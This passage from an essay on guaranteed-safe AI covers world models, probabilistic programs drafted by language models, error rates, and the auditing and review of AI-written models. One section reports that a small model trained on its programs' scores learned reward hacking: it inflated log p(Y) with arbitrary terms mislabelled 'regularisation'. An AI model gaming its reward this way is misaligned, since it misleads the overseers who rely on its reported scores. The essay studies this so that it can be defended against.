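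As one defence, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by searching further. This makes the system less likely to find a plan that exploits errors in the model, but it wouldn't help in the example above, where every plan that passes is dangerous.

Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, so it could not choose a harmful solution from among many valid ones. Most practical problems have more than one solution, so she would also accept a limit on the system's choice. With 1,024 acceptable plans, for instance, its choice can carry up to 10 bits of information. Neither version helps if the model is wrong about a plan it allows.

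She also restricts the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might find effects missing from the model, and a proof relative to that model would not cover them.

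## Who writes the model and who checks it

Each of these defences needs somebody to write a world model first. People wrote Sherpa, FRED and the lockdown models by hand, but language models can now draft probabilistic programs. That could make world models available for many more AI systems, but an AI system might then be checked against a model it wrote itself.

### Building a model by hand

The safety specification determines what the model has to include. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than could really occur. If the specification concerns hospital overcrowding, the model can leave out the layout of the wards but must include how people will react when restrictions end.

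Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that most descriptions of world models focus too narrowly on physical objects, although many unforeseen consequences of AI arise among people. The epidemic forecasts support this argument, since most of the models did not explicitly allow for changes in people's behaviour.

When there are no data on a quantity, the modeller has to ask experts. Few people can state a whole distribution, so the modeller asks for a central value and a range, then fits a distribution to the answers. Suppose an engineer estimates that a car on a wet road brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and is 90 per cent sure that the figure is between 4 and 6. A normal distribution fitted to these answers gives a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million that the figure is below 2. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, also fits the answers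 but gives a chance of about 1 in 340. The engineer's answers give no reason to prefer either distribution, so the modeller has to choose, and the choice changes the estimated chance by a factor of more than 7,000.

Asking about extreme cases helps only if the expert has some experience of them. The modeller can also simulate from the prior and show the expert the results, because a list of simulated stopping distances is easier to judge than the parameters of a distribution. The modeller then fits the program to whatever data exist, runs predictive checks and revises the program.

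Modellers can't do the simulation step before fitting if they use an improper prior. Such a prior gives the possible values an infinite total weight, so nobody can draw a value from it. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, collected 1,163 Stan models from the web and found that 38 per cent would need more than minor changes to fit a stricter version of the language. Improper priors were one of the most common reasons.

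The amount of work varies enormously, from weeks for the first lockdown models to decades for Sherpa.

### Programs drafted by language models

In an early version of this approach, from 2023, a language model translated English sentences into code that conditioned or queried a probabilistic program. The program itself already existed. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write the program as well. Given a description of some canoe races and questions about the rowers, their system works in four steps:

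1. It translates the race results and the questions into code, with placeholders for quantities that it has not defined yet, such as a rower's strength.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which.
3. It writes a program in WebPPL that defines all these quantities.
4. It answers the questions by rejection sampling.

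In the first two steps, the language model generates several candidates and scores them to choose the best. In the third, the system accepts the first program that runs.

Wong and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, on invented sports tournaments. In three experiments, with 78, 80 and 20 participants, people judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. The descriptions in the third experiment included surprises that other participants had made up, such as an energy drink or an injured shoulder. The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as two halves of the participants matched each other. They were also closer to people's answers than the same language model's answers without a program, especially in the third experiment.

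The researchers wanted to understand human reasoning, so they measured agreement with people. The results don't show whether the programs predicted anything correctly, and a safety case needs that evidence.

Reading the generated code revealed mistakes. Sometimes the English notes defined a team's speed as the average of its rowers' speeds, but the program didn't take an average. The system also had trouble with injuries that affect only later matches, until the researchers gave it code for handling the order of events.

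Other systems also criticise and revise their programs in a loop. *AutoStan* (2026) describes a 2024 system by Li and colleagues in which a language model proposes a PyMC program, software fits it, and the language model then criticises the fit as a domain expert would. AutoStan itself relies on a numerical score for how well each Stan program predicts data. *RefineStat* (2025) uses small language models and replaces the prior or the likelihood when a program fails standard diagnostics. It reports that the results sometimes equalled those of GPT-4 and of programs written by human developers.

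Language models can also write simulators for planning. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), a language model writes code that predicts how each action changes an environment, and a more abstract model limits which plans the system has to consider.

*AI4BayesCode* (2026) evaluates Claude Opus 4.7 on 136 Bayesian models, each with a plain-language description and a script that generates data to match. Because the described model is correct by construction, the benchmark tests whether the AI can turn a description into working inference code, but not whether it would have chosen the right model.

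### How often the drafts are wrong

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models descriptions of nine kinds of statistical task, with no hint about the right distribution, and asked each model for 45 programs. Depending on the model, between 74 and 100 per cent of the programs ran. Of those that ran, the share with a serious statistical error ranged from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini. It was 24 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5.1. A typical error was to use a distribution that allowed too little variation.

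The samples are too small to rank the better models. Claude's 15 per cent is about 6 programs out of 40, which is compatible with a true error rate from 7 to 29 per cent. The language models also seem to have written their first drafts from the description alone, and a human statistician who hadn't seen the data would have made some of the same errors.

Basic software tests caught none of them, because the tests checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape. Wong and colleagues' system chose its programs using this same very weak kind of test.

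Xu and colleagues then made 200 test cases by planting errors in correct programs, and tried to find the errors with the checks that statisticians use. Predictive checks alone caught 56 per cent. Simulation-based calibration alone, which uses no real data, caught 5 per cent and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of correct programs, so it did not help to tell faulty programs from correct ones. A combination of checks that needed no correct program for comparison caught 62 per cent, and adding an automatic search through standard models raised this to 78 per cent. Comparing each program with the correct one, which nobody has in a real project, raised it to 88 per cent.

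Checks can also help a language model correct its work. Xu and colleagues gave seven of the more capable models up to three attempts to fix each of 98 faulty programs that those models had written, and varied the kind of feedback they received.

| Feedback | Programs fixed |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
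| A summary of the data | 46% |
| None, only a request to try again | 46% |
| A report that all software tests had passed | 36% |

The last row suggests that a misleading all-clear is worse than no feedback, and the experiments with planted errors showed the same effect. The advantage of the statistical checks over a language-model reviewer is less certain and did not hold for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed all its faulty programs when simply asked to try again, but only 71 per cent when it was given the results of the checks.

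Xu and colleagues acknowledge that checks like these can't detect a wrong causal structure if it makes the same predictions as the right one. Both programs for the overheating plant would pass, although one of them would approve disconnecting the alarm.

### Programs that inflate their own score

The language models in that study had no incentive to cheat. Karwowski, Staton and colleagues examined what happens when training rewards a model for the score of its programs. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs that explained three yes-or-no results. The reward was log p(Y), the log probability of the data, calculated by running the program.

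In a valid program, the probabilities of all eight possible sequences add up to 1. With a uniform prior on the chance of a yes, for example, three yeses and three noes each have probability 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences has probability 1/12. No probability can exceed 1, so the log score can't exceed zero. Yet some of the generated programs scored 20, the highest reward the training allowed, which corresponds to a probability of about 485 million.

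Some programs inflated their scores by adding arbitrary terms, which PyMC permits because statisticians have legitimate uses for them. One program added −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶) and labelled it "regularisation", the name of a standard technique for keeping estimates moderate. When p is exactly 0.5, this term adds about 138 to the log score, whatever the data. A reviewer who trusted the label could easily miss the inflated score.

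Programs whose probabilities did not add up to 1 appeared by the fifth training step in both runs. Impossible scores remained rare, at less than 0.4 per cent of the valid programs, but the runs lasted fewer than 30 steps.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a restricted language with three main rules: a program must observe each data point exactly once, can't add arbitrary terms to the score, and can't add two densities together. They prove that any program that follows them gives the possible data a total probability of 1. Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 of the cheating programs they selected and accepted the one honest program they tried. It may miss other tricks, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs. Stan is easier to restrict because its syntax allows less.

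These rules make the score trustworthy, but a program that follows them can still model the system incorrectly, for example by leaving out the weather or reversing cause and effect.

### Inferring theories from data

A system could infer a probability distribution over many theories from data, instead of having someone write one model. On a small scale, *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) searches through possible program structures for one that makes the data probable. It penalises recursive programs that might never stop, and keeps only one program at the end. AutoStan describes ModelSMC, a 2026 system that treats whole models as the particles in sequential Monte Carlo, so it can keep several theories at once.

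Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would do this for any statement about the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and argues that it would be safe. The first step is to rewrite the training data to separate what people said from what is true. If a newspaper reports that a plant is safe, the data record only that the newspaper said so on a certain date. Whether the plant is safe becomes a latent variable. The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

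A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to approximate the posterior probability of any such statement. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for the evidence, and the system can average over these. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the log odds of harm with and without the release. If the release would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, for instance, the log odds would rise by 0.70. The system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set threshold.

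Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it therefore has no reason to develop goals of its own. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, compares it to a scientist who reports the best explanation instead of trying to change the world. The main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of Predictors that meet the training objective equally well, if we draw them in the way that training initialises them. C caps the factor by which training can raise that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't supply values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated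 false predictions, and that C is small because training gives no direct signal in favour of dangerous Predictors. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements of R or C.

Even if C and R are tiny, the theorem doesn't solve the problem of misspecification. It defines danger relative to the posterior, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. It also excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The proposal mainly addresses the worry that an AI system might give false predictions to achieve its goals, rather than the worry that its model might be inaccurate.

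*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. This is true of purely observational data, as the overheating plant shows. But the system doesn't have to run experiments itself, because its data would include medical studies and other experiments that people have done, and later versions could learn from new ones. The objection is stronger for questions that nobody has studied by experiment, including many about new technology.

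A Scientist AI would also be harder to audit than a written program. It can show the statements behind an answer in plain language, but a neural network produces their probabilities, so a reviewer can't look up the source of each probability. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements.

### What a reviewer can see in a program

A reviewer can at least find every number in a written program. One of the programs from the sports experiments multiplies an athlete's strength by 1.3 after an energy drink, and another multiplies it by 0.7 after a pulled muscle. Neither number appears in the participants' comments. A reviewer can ask for evidence for each number or replace it with a range.

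Some errors can be found only by thinking about how the code will behave. The same system wrote that an inexperienced canoeist puts in less effort and "is probably less strong". The program defines an inexperienced canoeist as one whose effort and strength are both below certain limits. Every line looks reasonable, but if a spectator says that Quinn is a newcomer, conditioning on this makes it certain, rather than just probable, that Quinn is weak.

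Omissions are harder to find because there is no line to question. A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice that a braking model omits ice. A reviewer who approves assumptions one at a time can also easily miss their combined effect. Suppose a forecast is the product of ten uncertain factors, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of its central value. If they are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the forecast has a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of 6.4 of its central value. If they all rise and fall together, the factor is about 360.

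Xu and colleagues' planted errors give some idea of how many mistakes a reviewer can find by reading a program. They classified an error as visible if a competent programmer could find it from the code and a neutral description of the task, without the data. Only 6 of their 20 kinds of faulty program had visible errors. The other 14 were standard models that were wrong for the data.

That classification was the researchers' own judgement, and their reviewers were language models. Wong and colleagues found errors by reading the code, but they did not measure how many they missed. So neither study shows how well people audit probabilistic programs, and the case for human auditing depends heavily on this. A fairly simple experiment could measure it by planting known errors in realistic models, giving the models to experts with and without the data, and counting how many errors they find.

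### When the same AI writes the model

Suppose an AI system writes a world model, proposes a plan and proves that the plan is safe in that model. A small program can check the proof, but not whether the model is right. The model can be wrong even if the system isn't deceptive. If the system doesn't know about ice, it will leave ice out of both the plan and the model, and the proof will still be valid.

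A second AI system can review the model, but the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose the first system leaves something important out of 10 per cent of its models, and half of these omissions fall in blind spots that both systems share. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the rest, 6 per cent of the models still have a serious omission. If the systems shared no blind spots and the reviewer caught 80 per cent of all the omissions, the figure would be 2 per cent.

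Data that the AI system neither collected nor saw provide a more independent check, because the system can't fit its model to them. But they won't settle every causal question or reveal harms that haven't happened yet. Fixed rules like those for Stan also help because they don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they cover only a narrow class of errors. So people who know the subject still have to examine the model's assumptions.

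Ammann reaches a similar conclusion in her plan for ARIA's programme. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore plans tools to help people state what they know, including knowledge that is tacit or spread across several organisations. Other tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and point reviewers to the decisions that matter most. Ammann hopes a small team could then oversee a much larger group of AI agents. She also wants a regulator or another company to be able to confirm that a proof is about the system actually in use.

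Some of these decisions are not technical. An epidemiologist can estimate the probability that hospitals run out of beds, but expertise in epidemics doesn't determine whether a 1 per cent chance is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation. One topic of interest in Ammann's programme is how affected groups could negotiate these limits, even when their attitudes to risk are only partly known.

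The review tools are still only planned, and they could reintroduce the problem they are meant to solve. If an AI system chooses which edge cases the reviewers see, its blind spots will affect the audit as well as the model. The reviewers should therefore choose some cases themselves and draw others at random.
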